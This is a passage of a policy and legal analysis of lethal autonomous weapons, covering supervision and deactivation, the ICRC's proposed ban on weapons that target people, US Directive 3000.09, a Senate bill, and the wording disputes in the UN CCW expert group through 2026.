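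Planners may have days for that work, but its conclusions have to remain true until the last moment at which the weapon could strike. A simple illustrative calculation shows how quickly they can go out of date. Suppose planners have confirmed that an area contains no civilians, and civilians then enter at random at an average rate of r per hour. If a mission of T hours is divided into n short intervals, the chance of an arrival in any one of them is about rT/n, so the chance that nobody arrives during the mission is about (1 − rT/n)^n. As the intervals become shorter, this approaches exp(−rT).

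At r = 0.2, or one arrival every five hours on average, the chance that the area is still free of civilians is about 90% after half an hour and 30% after six hours. After nine hours, the endurance of the Harpy NG, it is 17%. A commander who wanted to be 95% sure would have to end the mission after about 15 minutes.

If arrivals rise in proportion to the size of the area, halving the area lowers the chance of an arrival as much as halving the time does. An area ten times as large would have two arrivals per hour, and the chance that it is still empty after half an hour would fall from 90% to 37%.

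Real civilians do not arrive at random, since they commute at regular hours and flee in columns, sometimes because of the fighting that the weapon is part of. Planners will also seldom know r with confidence. A civilian's arrival does not automatically make a strike unlawful, because the civilian may be far from any target. In this respect, the ICRC's restriction to places without civilians is stricter than the rule of proportionality.

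The same formula suggests why a treaty could hardly set one maximum duration for all weapons. On an empty stretch of ocean, where r might be 0.002, the chance that no civilian has arrived after six hours is still about 99%. The ICRC does not propose fixed thresholds for area or time, but its representative told the GGE that all the measures in the draft text are required, even if their details vary from case to case. Canada did not regard them as cumulative obligations. Bangladesh, according to the United Nations transcript, worried that phrases such as "can limit" would turn essential safeguards into options. If a limit has no number, the commander decides how long is too long, so the limit's value depends on whether anyone else can question that decision.

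### Supervision and timely deactivation

Supervision shortens how long the original judgement has to remain valid. If the operator in the example can see the whole area, checks it every ten minutes and can stop the weapon at once, the assumption that no civilians are present has to hold for ten minutes at a time instead of six hours. The chance that somebody arrives between two checks is about 3%.

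Boulanin and colleagues conclude that the law seems to require human supervision in all but the most static and predictable environments. The ICRC adds that instructions given before an attack are not sufficient precautions on their own, because the duty to cancel or suspend an unlawful attack continues after launch. It also argues that an attacker who can choose among several autonomous weapons may have to pick one that allows rapid intervention and deactivation.

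Limiting the number of weapons also reduces the number of people needed to supervise them. Boulanin and colleagues cite a formula from the researchers Robin Murphy and Jennifer Burke, in which the number of humans needed equals the number of vehicles plus the number of payloads on them, plus one safety officer. A single munition with one payload would need three people, and a swarm of 20 such munitions would need 41. Since one attraction of swarms is that they need fewer people than remote-controlled weapons, an army that followed the formula would lose much of that saving.

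The words "to the maximum extent feasible" in the 2025 list weaken the requirement, because an army that expects jamming could rely on self-destruction instead. A self-destruct timer caps T, but it cannot stop the attack if refugees arrive before it runs out. With such a weapon, civilians' safety would depend almost entirely on the limits the user set before launch.

### Whether advance limits can replace judgement of the target

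A critic can accept all of these limits and still object that nobody has judged the specific target the weapon hits. Approving a category of target differs from deciding to destroy a particular tank at a particular moment, given the people around it. Boulanin and colleagues concede much of this, writing that limits on a weapon's settings "would not be a substitute" for judgement in context, and that human involvement in earlier stages cannot replace control at the point of use.

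They also point out that autonomy removes the discretion not to shoot. A soldier may spare an enemy whom the law would allow him to kill, but an autonomous weapon will not unless a supervisor intervenes in time. Even a weapon programmed to hold fire when it detects a white flag would lack the flexibility to spare someone in a situation nobody had foreseen. Taken strictly, the ethical argument requires a person to reason about every use of force. Boulanin and colleagues think this would generally rule out autonomous weapons that endanger people or their property, with a possible exception for attacks on unoccupied military objects such as missiles and drones.

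The ICRC's restriction to military objectives by nature depends on the idea that judging a whole category of targets is enough if practically everything in it is a lawful target and will remain one. This works well for incoming missiles but less well for tanks, because destroying a tank must still offer a definite military advantage at the time of the strike. The ICRC claims only that these targets carry a lower risk.

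No such category exists for people, and this is the main legal reason for the proposed ban on autonomous weapons that target them. A person's protection can depend on intent. In the ICRC's example, a civilian who steals weapons from a military base for personal gain remains protected, but one who steals them to help the enemy is a lawful target while doing so. Surrender is also hard to define for a machine. Some states understand a white flag as surrender and others as a request to negotiate, and a soldier who puts down a rifle and raises his hands may look to a sensor like one about to shoulder it. An army using swarms that could not recognise surrender or injury might also violate the rule against conducting hostilities so that there are no survivors.

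The ban also has an ethical basis, on which the ICRC's view is close to ICRAC's. The ICRC's 2021 position states that "preserving human agency requires effective human deliberation", without which nobody has made a morally responsible decision or recognised the dignity of the person under attack. The ICRC has this concern about every autonomous weapon that endangers people, but considers it most acute when the weapon targets them directly.

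The ICRC's *Working Paper Submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (August 2026) proposes treaty language prohibiting weapons that people trigger by their "presence, proximity or contact", or whose target profile otherwise represents one or more persons. The quoted phrase echoes the existing ban on anti-personnel mines, which the ICRC regards as a precedent. The paper gives two further reasons for the ban: police forces might adopt such weapons, and armed groups and criminals might acquire them. It also asks governments to restore the restriction to military objectives by nature, which had dropped out of the draft text. Neither addition would confine autonomous weapons to places without civilians, a limit that is on the ICRC's own list. The ICRC was still willing to accept the draft as a sufficient basis for negotiations.

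Others have argued for the same ban, including Article 36 in *Targeting people* (2019). *The machines must not choose who dies* (Owuamanam, 2026) adds that people who can neither develop such weapons nor defend themselves against them will suffer the worst of the harm. The ban remains a proposal. On 20 November 2026 the ICRC (2026) regretted that the CCW's Review Conference had not agreed on a clear and immediate mandate to negotiate, and on 3 December the ICRC Humanitarian Law & Policy Blog's *Machines should not make life and death decisions* (2026) renewed the call for a ban.

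The ban would arguably be easiest to agree on while few armies have such weapons to give up. In 2021 the ICRC knew of no autonomous weapons apart from mines in use against people. Some remote-controlled sentry guns already selected human targets, but a person had to authorise each shot. The ICRC warned that a software upgrade, or merely a change of doctrine, could remove that step.

Even with the ban, autonomous weapons would kill people, because tanks and warships have crews. A crew that is wounded or trying to surrender has the same legal protection as a soldier on foot, but the target profile describes only the vehicle. The crew's best chance is a supervisor who notices in time, and the ICRC's 2025 list requires supervision only as far as feasible.

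## The case that existing law and commanders' judgement are enough

The ICRC says the law already requires control over a weapon's effects. Several military powers start from the same premise but, unlike the ICRC, argue that a further standard of human control is unnecessary. In their view, IHL already obliges people to judge who is a lawful target and how much civilian harm to expect. The United States has developed this position furthest, partly because it has had its own policy on autonomous weapons since 2012. Israel, Turkey and Russia take similar positions, though they differ over the word "control".

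### Why one standard may not suit every weapon

IHL applies to people, whatever weapon they use. A commander who attacks a crowded district without considering the residents breaks the rules on precautions, whether the attack uses artillery or an autonomous weapon. On this view, the law has no gap for a new standard to fill. The Lieber Institute's *Human Responsibility Retained* (2026), a blog post by the researchers Gerald Mako and Aasim Al-Thani, finds this argument and two others in every American intervention at the GGE. The second argument is that accountability stays with the commanders who set a mission's limits, the operators who monitor it and the lawyers who review a weapon before it enters service. The third is that fixed standards would hamper American forces against adversaries that observe none.

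The argument about adversaries is too broad, since it would count against any rule an enemy might ignore, including the ban on attacking civilians. It is more persuasive against a rule that would weaken a defence without making civilians safer, such as a duty to deliberate about each incoming missile.

The United States also objects to any single threshold for human input. In Mako and Al-Thani's example, a defensive system that shoots down drones may need less human input at the moment of use than a loitering munition in a city. A requirement strict enough for the city could leave a base undefended, and a looser one that suited the base would do little to protect the city's residents. Amoroso and Tamburrini start from the same observation but conclude that states should agree on a rule for each kind of weapon, whereas the American approach leaves the choice to each armed force.

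In 2025 the United States also objected to the term "human control". It told the GGE that the term was new, that IHL did not require it, and that states understood it differently, according to Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report, Vol. 13, No. 3*. It wanted the group to set out the existing rules in detail, along with measures that help armed forces follow them. This is a fair point about drafting. Even Roff and Moyes, who support meaningful human control, leave policymakers to define the term. If governments signed a treaty without defining it, they might still disagree about what it required.

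### Directive 3000.09

The American policy is Department of Defense Directive 3000.09, issued in November 2012. The department replaced it in January 2023 with a revised version, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (Department of Defense, 2023). An official quoted on a Department of Defense website called the revision "a clarification, not a major change". The 2023 text was still the basis of the American position in May 2026. In July 2026, Tan argued in *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* (2026) that the definitions needed only an update.

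The Department of Defense's original *DoDD 3000.09* (2012) introduced the central requirement that designers build weapons so that commanders and operators can apply "appropriate levels of human judgment" whenever force is used. Neither the original nor the 2023 version defines "appropriate". The 2023 version does make clear that judgement during planning counts, because the officials who review a new weapon consider both how commanders will plan its missions and how operators will use it.

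The directive defines a semi-autonomous weapon more precisely, as one that engages only individual targets or specific groups that an operator has selected, such as a particular formation of tanks. A model of tank or radar is not a specific group, so a munition that hunts for any radar of one model is autonomous, even though an operator chose the model.

Most autonomous weapons need approval from three senior officials before formal development and again before they enter service. The under secretary for policy and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff take part in both reviews. Before development, the officials verify that the design allows appropriate human judgement and accounts for risks to people and objects that are not targets. Before the weapon enters service, they verify that testing and training have demonstrated this. If the department later changes the weapon's algorithms,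 targets or environment so much that the original approval no longer covers it, the weapon needs a new review.

Some weapons are exempt from the review, including supervised systems that defend bases, ships and vehicles against sudden or large-scale attacks by targeting objects such as missiles. The deputy secretary of defense can also waive the review in cases of urgent military need, though the waiver clause does not cover the directive's design requirements.

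The directive is a limited legal safeguard because it is internal policy, which the department can rewrite without Congress. Harvard Law School's International Human Rights Clinic also points out that the directive does not apply to the CIA, which has played an active role in drone strikes abroad.

### A means of stopping without deliberation on each target

Suppose an operator sets a loitering munition to search for radars in a ten-kilometre square for two hours. Under the Department of Defense directive, testing must provide sufficient confidence that the munition will complete its engagements within that area and time. If the munition cannot do so, it must end the engagement or obtain further input from the operator before continuing. The operator's interface must give clear feedback on the munition's status and clear procedures for activating and deactivating its functions. If the munition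 uses artificial intelligence, the department's ethical principles also require the ability to disengage or deactivate it if it behaves in unintended ways.

None of these provisions requires anyone to examine the particular radar, or the people around it, before the munition dives. The directive thus shows that a national rule can require a means of stopping a weapon without requiring anyone to deliberate on each target.

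The means of stopping is also narrower than the one ICRAC wants. The cut-off depends on limits set in advance, so it would stop a munition that strayed outside the square but not one that found a radar inside it next to a bus. Somebody would have to notice the bus and intervene. The directive guarantees the power to intervene only for "operator-supervised" weapons, whose operators can by definition terminate an engagement before unacceptable damage occurs, and it does not require every autonomous weapon to be of this type. Deactivation procedures must exist in all cases, but the directive does not specify that these must work after launch. It treats jamming as one possible cause of failure and requires designers to minimise the consequences of failures, which it defines as reducing unintended engagements to acceptable levels while still meeting the mission's objectives.

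The United States promoted a similar safeguard abroad through the non-binding Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy, which it launched in 2023. The declaration asks states to guard against failures in military AI, for example by being able to disengage or deactivate a system that behaves in unintended ways. It contains no similar measure on time to deliberate, and its disengagement clause deals more with malfunctions than with changed circumstances. For example, a munition that correctly identifies a radar and dives at it is behaving as intended, even if a bus has just arrived there.

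### "Good faith human judgement and care"

According to the Lieber Institute post, the American delegation rejected the term "human control" in March 2026 and proposed "good faith human judgement and care" instead. The delegation argued that this wording better reflected the flexible standard in American policy and still satisfied IHL. The wording would require a commander to take the decision seriously, but would not in itself require a communications link, an abort command or a minimum time to deliberate.

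The United States made more specific proposals at the GGE's session of late August and early September. According to the United Nations transcript, its representative named three measures that the rules on attacks always require: a responsible chain of human command, an assessment of the weapon's anticipated effects, and steps to limit civilian harm. How thorough each had to be would depend on what was feasible. A commander with less time, for instance, can do less assessment. The United States thus treats time as one of the circumstances of an attack, while ICRAC treats sufficient time as a condition for attacking at all.

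The United States proposed adding measures for monitoring the weapon and for redirecting, suspending or cancelling an engagement, but only "to the extent feasible". It was responding to Ireland and others, who worried that a long time might pass between the human judgement and the strike. The American wording was stricter than the chair's in one respect. The chair's draft called for ensuring that users "can" limit a weapon's effects, and the United States replied that the law requires users to limit them where necessary.

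However, it opposed the phrase "in a timely manner" for deactivation, because IHL sets no abstract time limits on how a weapon operates. It preferred to require deactivation, where feasible, once a weapon no longer serves the military purpose for which the user activated it, wording adapted from the CCW's rules on mines. This would not protect refugees beside a working radar, since destroying the radar would still serve a military purpose. They would have to rely on the separate measure on suspension, which applies only where suspension is feasible.

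### Israel, Turkey and Russia in September 2026

The United Nations produces its transcripts by speech recognition and does not treat them as official records, so the substance of these governments' statements is more certain than their exact wording.

Israel supported the session's change to "control and human judgment" because it thought the previous word order invited readers to infer ongoing human control over the weapon. In its view, people may exercise judgement through the system's design, its operating limits, the planning of the mission and the decision to activate it, none of which implies continuous supervision. Israel also wanted to delete a clause requiring people to determine, from the anticipated effects, that an attack will comply with the law. It feared that others would read the clause as requiring a human determination for each specific use. It argued that the text should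 focus on the legal outcome and leave the decision-making process open.

This argument fits some parts of IHL better than others. The prohibition on attacking civilians is largely about whom an attacker targets, but the rules on precautions are about process. An attacker who makes no effort to verify a target has broken them even if the target turns out to be military. At the same session, the United Kingdom pointed out that Article 57 requires judgements about expected effects and anticipated military advantage.

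In another statement recorded by the United Nations, Israel said that once personnel have determined the specific target, a human has made the critical judgement. This argument is convincing for a missile aimed at a known building, but it leaves open whether a human has made that judgement when a weapon's users approve only a description and the weapon finds something that matches.

Turkey mainly wanted to prevent the agreed text from creating obligations. On 4 September, shortly before the GGE adopted its report, the Turkish representative stated for the record that references to control and human judgement set no legal standard beyond existing IHL and do not require constant direct human control in every phase of a weapon's use, according to a separate United Nations transcript. The representative also said that the word "must" in the text applies to each state only to the extent of that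 state's own obligations. Turkey noted that it is not a party to Additional Protocol I, and added that accepting the wording did not mean it reflected customary law. Turkey could point to this statement if its critics later cited the report as evidence of a customary duty.

The following week, at the meeting recorded in the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, Russia said it saw no convincing argument for new restrictions or prohibitions and expected autonomous weapons to bring considerable humanitarian advantages. Unlike the United States, it readily used the term "human control", which it called an important element in complying with IHL, but it held that states should decide the specific forms and methods of control for themselves. Under that approach, a state whose crews only launch a weapon and wait could still claim to control it. Austria warned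 at the same meeting that a "myriad of national approaches and interpretations" could undermine the law.

### Whether reasonableness is a usable test

Critics object that this kind of language sets no testable threshold. Human Rights Watch (2023) called the revised American directive a missed opportunity to clarify the ambiguities of the first, and the Arms Control Association noted that it again left "appropriate levels of human judgment" unexplained. The senior officials who review weapons must verify that each allows appropriate judgement, but outsiders cannot tell what would make them reject one. Mako and Al-Thani accept that the American model may offer real flexibility, but they want minimum review procedures, systems that are easier to explain, and stricter control of high-risk functions. Without these, they expect human judgement to become a formality when operators face a flood of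 AI-generated targets, as they think happened in Gaza.

At the GGE, Pakistan made the objection more precise by distinguishing care, a standard of conduct, from capacity, an ability to act. If a rule demands only care, a diligent commander complies with it even if nobody can restrain the weapon once it is in the air. Norway said a judgement before activation is sometimes enough, but not always, because the duty of constant care requires people to reassess an attack as circumstances change. It added that this does not require constant direct control, only that people be able to apply a new judgement to the weapon when the law calls for one. Sri Lanka warned that militaries could invoke the operational context to lower the standard whenever it suited them.

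The states that reject a new standard can reply that IHL has always relied on reasonableness and has no formula for proportionality. Singapore observed that the law concerns a weapon's expected effects and does not require perfect prediction. Ukraine cited the "reasonable military commander", a standard that the international tribunal for the former Yugoslavia developed for judging proportionality decisions after the fact. The critics' wording is no more exact, since ICRAC's "enough time" to deliberate is about as open as "appropriate levels" of judgement. ICRAC's wording does at least give testers something to examine, which is whether operators have time to consider the target and the likely harm.

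Reasonableness is a good test of what a commander did with the available facts, but it does less to ensure that the facts reach anyone. If a munition sends no information back, a court could still ask whether it was reasonable to launch it in that place, because the duty to take precautions covers the choice of weapon. This is where the case for existing law is strongest. But the court would ask only after the strike, if at all, while engineers have to decide years earlier whether to include a communications link.

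The reasonable commander standard also does not clearly favour the states that oppose new rules. Ukraine invoked it to support the clause that Israel wanted to delete, arguing that the law already expects decision-makers to anticipate an attack's effects.

### A Senate bill with stricter rules

Congress could set a firmer standard in American law without waiting for a treaty. On 8 June 2026 Senator Adam Schiff introduced S.4697, the *Human Authority in Lethal Operations Act of 2026*, and the Senate referred it to the Armed Services Committee. The bill would write much of the directive into statute and tighten several provisions. It would cover autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons that use artificial intelligence to recommend, prioritise or engage targets, including some systems in which a human selects every target.

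| Subject | Department of Defense directive | U.S. Senate bill, as introduced |
|---|---|---|
| Human judgement | "Appropriate levels", by commanders and operators | "Ultimate discretion, judgment, and control", by a designated commander |
| Engagement outside set limits | Weapon ends it or obtains operator input | Weapon ends it until an operator and commander have evaluated it |
| Means of stopping | Clear procedures to deactivate functions | Clear procedures to terminate and disable all functions |
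| Lost communications | No specific rule on engagement | Unmanned weapons may not engage targets that no authorised operator has selected |
| Time to judge | No requirement | Tests "may" examine whether operators have enough |

The bill would require operators to analyse the system's output instead of just accepting it. The weapon would have to show them the quality of its data in real time or close to it, and keep records of the operators' actions for later review. But responsibility would rest with the designated commander, defined as the highest-ranking commissioned officer with command authority over the weapon, who could be far from the operator's screen. The bill would also make the commander accountable for "each engagement or class of engagements", which suggests that one decision could cover many strikes.

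The rule on lost communications could matter most for loitering munitions. If an enemy jammed a munition's link, the munition could in principle no longer select its own targets. But the bill allows the operator to have selected "general classes or specific types of targets" beforehand. A government lawyer could argue that choosing a model of radar before launch is enough, which would let the munition keep searching for and attacking radars of that model.

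The bill is much weaker on deliberation. It mentions operators having enough time only in its testing provisions, which allow evaluators to check this but do not require them to. It also exempts defences against incoming rockets and missiles when there is no time for a human to authorise each engagement, provided that death or serious injury is not foreseeable. The same exemption lists "unmanned aircraft systems", which could exempt drones themselves, though the drafters presumably meant defences against them.

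If Congress passed the bill, it would take effect 180 days later. The department would then have another 180 days to review weapons already in service, and would have to stop using any it could not certify as compliant.

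## How the wording changed in the United Nations talks, 2019 to November 2026

Governments that want firm rules for operators and governments that consider existing law sufficient have to agree on every sentence the GGE adopts. On 4 September 2026 they adopted a non-binding set of elements for a possible instrument. The drafts leading up to it included a means of stopping the weapon, as a measure on deactivation. Time to deliberate was not in the December 2025 draft or among the measures that governments debated in September 2026. In November 2026 the parties to the CCW failed to agree on a mandate to negotiate a treaty.

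### From principles to a list of measures

ICRAC proposed both conditions to governments in March 2019, but the report the GGE adopted later that year includes neither in the form ICRAC proposed. Under the report's eleven guiding principles, humans must remain responsible for decisions to use weapons, and human-machine interaction may take various forms at various stages of a weapon's life.

The report came closest to a duty to suspend in paragraph 23(f). The American delegation said that this paragraph included the idea that international humanitarian law could require people to intervene in a weapon's operation, to the extent feasible (United Nations transcript, afternoon of 1 September 2026). Paragraph 17(f), on judgement, refers to decisions that people make in good faith on the information available to them at the time. A commander who has one minute can meet that standard by deciding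 in good faith within it, so the paragraph gives no ground for demanding more time.

In its 2023 report, the group listed practical measures for the first time. Where necessary, states "should" limit the types of target and the duration, area and scale of an operation, and should train operators. The list included no means of stopping a weapon after launch. The report also called for "control" without the word "human", and the United States later cited that omission to argue that the group had never agreed on "human control".

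Robert in den Bosch, the Dutch ambassador who chaired the talks from 2024, began circulating the rolling text. Reaching Critical Will's *Documents from the 2025 CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2025) lists versions of 26 November 2024 and 12 May 2025, with partial revisions in between. By 2025 the debate centred on the phrase "context-appropriate human judgement and control", to which the chair devoted a background paper. Supporters of stricter rules already regarded the phrase as a concession. In September 2026, Sweden and Belgium reminded the group that they had started from "meaningful human control".

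### What the December 2025 draft asked for

The GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), dated 18 December, combines prohibitions with recommendations. It would prohibit the use of autonomous weapons whose effects in attack people cannot anticipate and limit as IHL requires. For other autonomous weapons, states "should ensure" context-appropriate human judgement and control through five measures:

- a responsible chain of command, in which a human assesses the legal obligations
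- limits on the types of target, the duration, the area and the number of engagements
- no significant change to the mission's parameters by the weapon itself without human intervention
- timely deactivation "and/or" a mechanism by which the weapon destroys, deactivates or neutralises itself
- a defined perimeter, and use against "military objects" only.

The words "and/or" considerably weaken the fourth measure. A state could comply with only a self-destruct timer, which gives the operator no way to intervene, or with only an abort command, which jamming could defeat. ICRAC's condition was that somebody must be able to suspend the attack rapidly, while this measure concerns the weapon. An operator who can only switch a weapon off cannot pause the attack to check a doubtful target and then resume.

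The draft has no provision on how much time anyone should have to deliberate. Several provisions would help a person who does have time: states should train their personnel, provide interfaces that people can understand, and take measures against automation bias "as much as possible". But a well-trained operator with a clear screen may still have only two seconds. A time requirement was already missing before the bargaining of September 2026, and no government asked for a minimum or sufficient time to deliberate during the full day of debate on the human role on 1 September.

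The table shows how the wording changed up to that day. The July 2026 draft is the first version of the group's final report, and the last row lists the changes the chair proposed to that draft before the September session.

| Version | Human involvement | Limits on targets and strikes | Means of stopping |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 report | Human responsibility; interaction in various forms | No list of limits | Intervention "to the extent feasible" |
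| 2023 report | "Control" | Target types, duration, area, scale | None listed |
| December 2025 | "Context-appropriate human judgement and control" | As in 2023, plus number of engagements, a perimeter and military objects only | Timely deactivation "and/or" a built-in mechanism |
| July 2026 draft | "Human judgement and control", not constant or direct | Number of engagements kept; restriction to military objects gone | Timely deactivation or neutralisation |
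| Chair's proposal, debated 1 September | "Control and human judgment", exercised directly or indirectly | Number of engagements gone | Unchanged |

The UN's disarmament office also lists a rolling text dated 5 June 2026 (UNODA, 2026). Ireland said in September that it was more comfortable with the June language than with the later language.

### Why the word order mattered

The chair explained the reversal on the morning of 1 September. Some delegations had told him that putting "human" directly before "control" was ambiguous. To balance the change, he added a sentence saying that human beings exercise control directly or indirectly, provided they determine from the attack's anticipated effects that the weapon's use will comply with international humanitarian law (IHL). He called the two changes a package deal, according to the United Nations transcript.

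The practical question was whether safeguards built into a weapon could count as control. The United States said that armed forces had built automated measures of control into weapons for decades, and that these measures carried out human judgements about the law. The United Kingdom agreed that human mechanisms were only one part of the controls a lawful attack might need. On this reading, an officer might judge on Monday that an area is safe to attack, and a timer and a geographical boundary might control the attack on Tuesday.

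Portugal objected that readers could take the new order to allow control without a human involved. Egypt argued that judgement gives control its purpose, so a text that puts control first might allow a state to rely on technical mechanisms and treat human judgement as an afterthought. Austria found the reversal illogical, because a person has to judge a situation before deciding what control it needs, and may have to do so repeatedly.

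Egypt and Austria raised a valid concern about substance, but word order could not resolve it. "Human judgement and control" would also have permitted a single judgement before launch unless another sentence ruled that out. Germany preferred the old order but cared more about the content of the paragraphs. Norway, Mexico and Spain were prepared to accept the new order if the rest of the package was strong enough.

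Israel and the United States criticized the added sentence because they thought it demanded a specific legal determination that IHL does not require. New Zealand, Norway and Pakistan feared that making the determination would be enough to comply with IHL. New Zealand suggested requiring a determination that the use "will be carried out in compliance" with IHL, so that compliance would depend on what happened in the attack as well as on the determination made beforehand.

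### Ireland's proposal

Ireland offered a replacement for the paragraph. It accepted "control and human judgment" and stated that this did not imply constant direct human control. But however people exercised control, they would have to keep the judgment needed to determine that the weapon's effects would comply with international humanitarian law in the circumstances of its use. They "must retain the capacity to give effect to that judgment", and must do so "throughout the operation of the system".

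This proposal came closer than any other made that day to combining the two duties. Ireland said it wanted to prevent one determination before activation from "standing in for human judgment indefinitely". It argued that the longer a weapon operates alone, the wider the gap between the judgement and the use of force, and the less the judgement means. Ireland did not ask for time to deliberate before each strike. But if people must be able to act on their judgement for as long as the weapon is operating, someone has to be able to stop or redirect it. Ireland said that existing practice already met this standard.

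Brazil, Mexico, Panama, Colombia and Pakistan supported the proposal, and France, Denmark and Peru saw promise in it. Israel had serious concerns, and South Korea wanted more time to study it. Germany liked most of the sentence but thought its last phrase, "throughout the operation of the system", could imply constant oversight, contradicting the assurance earlier in the paragraph. Singapore feared the same for air defence. Finland pointed out that every weapon reaches a point after which nobody can abort the attack, and that software on board an autonomous weapon might be able to abort later than its operator could. Germany and Finland both proposed deleting the last phrase.

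Finland's objection is correct for the last moments before impact, since no rule can oblige an operator to recall a munition a metre from its target. But without the phrase, the sentence would no longer specify when the capacity must exist, and a government could argue that it need exist only until launch.

Norway tried to meet both concerns. It proposed that people retain the capacity "including where reassessment is required by changing circumstances", and explained that they need it only when the law calls for a judgement. This would tie the requirement to the duty in Article 57 to cancel or suspend an attack, but it would not settle the article's main uncertainty, which is who must be watching when the circumstances change.

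The chair moved the dispute to informal evening meetings. On 3 September he told delegates that the revised paragraph reflected the previous evening's discussion, but he did not read it out. He scheduled another informal meeting on the paragraph for that night.

### "Must", "should" and "can"

In texts of this kind, "must" and "shall" normally signal an obligation and "should" a recommendation. The chair tried to avoid choosing between them in the paragraphs on control. He introduced the list of measures by saying only that they "include, inter alia" the items listed, with no verb of obligation. Norway called this "quite clever" because it made the measures neither mandatory nor optional.

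Several governments wanted to settle whether the measures were mandatory. Ireland and Belgium insisted on mandatory wording in the introduction to the list. Ireland argued that if the group accepted the reversed word order and also made the measures illustrative, the text would merely restate IHL. Egypt complained that the list did not specify who had to act, and wanted it to begin with the word "states", followed by "shall" or "should". Israel proposed that measures "can include, where appropriate" the items listed. India preferred the 2023 wording, under which states should act where necessary. Pakistan favoured an obligation but would accept the chair's ambiguous wording if the alternative was to make the measures optional.

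The dispute was partly about whether the measures were cumulative, so that states had to apply all of them. The ICRC told the group that it regards all of them as required, while Czechia rejected a "mandatory and cumulative checklist" and Australia could not support wording that required the measures in all circumstances. If the measures are cumulative, a state that limits a munition to a small area for ten minutes must still ensure that the operator can deactivate it in time, whereas if they are examples, the state may decide that the limits are enough and leave out the abort command.

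The word "can" caused a separate problem, because the draft asked states to ensure that weapons "can" be deactivated but did not require anyone to deactivate them. The ICRC noted this to show that the measures were already modest. The measure would be met even if a supervisor ignored an abort button, although the supervisor might well break the duty in Article 57 to suspend an unlawful attack.

One paragraph of the December draft provided that states "shall refrain" from manufacturing or acquiring autonomous weapons that nobody can use lawfully. By September some delegations would not accept "shall" because it implied a treaty. The chair feared that "should" would weaken existing obligations, so he removed the paragraph and left the subject to any future negotiations, according to the United Nations transcript of 3 September. Austria and Brazil regretted the removal.

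### Disagreement over deactivation

Few delegations opposed the deactivation measure outright, but several major military powers wanted to loosen it. India said that, depending on a weapon's design, deactivating it might not always be possible, let alone in a timely manner. It wanted the wording to allow other ways of aborting an attack, such as redirecting the weapon to another target. China said that some small weapons deactivate themselves when they lose their connection. It proposed that developers build in deactivation and self-destruction "as needed", which would have made the measure advice on designing weapons rather than a standard for using them.

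The United States objected to "in a timely manner", for the reasons already described, and proposed adding a separate measure on suspending an engagement where feasible. This measure was closer to ICRAC's condition than the chair's draft in one respect, because it concerned the engagement and not only the weapon. But the qualifier "feasible" made the measure much weaker.

Spain and the United Arab Emirates defended the reference to timeliness, and Sri Lanka said timely deactivation requires real-time control. Cuba asked the group to add an effective capacity for human intervention, correction or deactivation. None of these governments proposed a number of seconds or a test for what is timely. A fixed number would be hard to apply to both a mine that lies in place for a month and a missile that flies for a minute, but without any test a state can call almost any delay timely.

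### The missing limits on targets and engagements

Two limits disappeared from the text in 2026. One was a restriction on targets, which had been in both the May and December 2025 versions. The ICRC cites both versions as restricting autonomous weapons to military objectives by nature, although the December text refers more loosely to "military objects". The July 2026 draft omitted the restriction. Stop Killer Robots, a coalition of campaign groups, regretted its removal. On 1 September, the ICRC asked the UN group to reinstate it in the text then on the screen, without success.

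The chair also deleted the limit on the number of engagements that a weapon may undertake autonomously. He wanted to streamline the text, and saw no consensus that the group needed the phrase alongside a limit on "the scale of the operation". Czechia added that a weapon facing many incoming threats may have to fire many times within seconds, so the number of engagements is weak evidence of whether its use is lawful. Italy thought a cap could lead armies to deploy more systems, since two weapons permitted five strikes each can carry out as many strikes as one permitted ten. Germany, Denmark, Spain, South Korea, Turkey and Russia also accepted or welcomed the deletion.

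Egypt replied that the cap on the number of engagements was one of the few safeguards in the text that anyone could count and verify. Portugal, Nigeria and the ICRC wanted it restored, and Stop Killer Robots doubted that a weapon without such a limit could be lawful.

Norway made the most practical argument for the cap, that a weapon reaching its limit would need some kind of reauthorisation before it struck again. A limit of three engagements would force a pause after the third, when a person could reconsider whether to continue the attack. No other measure in the draft would have created a chance to deliberate during an attack. Czechia's objection is strong for anti-missile guns but hardly applies to a munition that searches for vehicles over several hours. The group could have exempted only the guns, but it removed the cap for both types of weapon.

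### Adoption on 4 September

Reactions to the chair's revised draft of 3 September were mostly favourable but seldom enthusiastic. Switzerland called it the minimum basis for moving forward and warned against diluting it further. Brazil described it as a landing zone, and South Korea was ready to accept it unchanged. France reminded the others that the text was not a treaty and that the group had no mandate to negotiate one.

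The chair had also split up the list of measures, so the responsible chain of command was now listed separately from the human assessment of legal obligations. A human had to approve changes to the mission's parameters if they were "material", a term that New Zealand had suggested because a small change can have large effects. The renumbering makes the drafts hard to compare. The measures were in paragraph 36 in July, 38 on 1 September, 37 on 3 September and, judging by Turkey's references, 36 again the next day.

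Before adoption, the chair recorded how the group understood paragraph 25, which describes the weapons the text covers. The paragraph excludes a system if the people planning or carrying out an attack have determined the specific target or group of targets. According to the United Nations transcript of 4 September, the chair explained that a group of targets means a particular formation that those people have identified themselves, not a category within which the weapon chooses. A state therefore cannot avoid the measures on control by arguing that its operator selected "enemy radars" as a group.

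The group adopted its report that evening. In the EJIL: Talk! post *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026), the legal scholar Aurel Sari calls it a significant diplomatic breakthrough but considers the definition a mixed success. The November 2024 text had described an "integrated combination" of weapons and components. Paragraph 25 of the adopted report uses a looser test, components "operating together", and requires that the combination be capable of engaging a target "in a way that results in loss of life". A weapon that can kill is therefore covered even when its user aims it only at equipment. Sari adds that the wording might bring in parts of a wider sensor network merely because they could contribute to an attack.

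The adopted text uses the phrase "control and human judgment" for the human role. The drafts are a less certain guide to its final clause on deactivation, because governments were still disputing the words "in a timely manner" on 1 September and held the remaining negotiations in informal meetings. Nothing in the chair's account of the revised draft suggests that governments added a requirement of time to deliberate at that late stage.

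Turkey stated its reservations at the last formal sitting before adoption. It said that the text created no new standards, and that the measure on mission parameters does not rule out autonomous functions, including for self-protection and navigation, within limits a human has already authorised. It also repeated that the group's work should not become a step towards a binding instrument. The chair agreed to publish the statement, and no other delegation spoke when he asked. *The Express Tribune's UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons (2026)* reported that the Dutch foreign minister announced the consensus of 128 states the next day, before the text was public.

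### The Review Conference of November 2026

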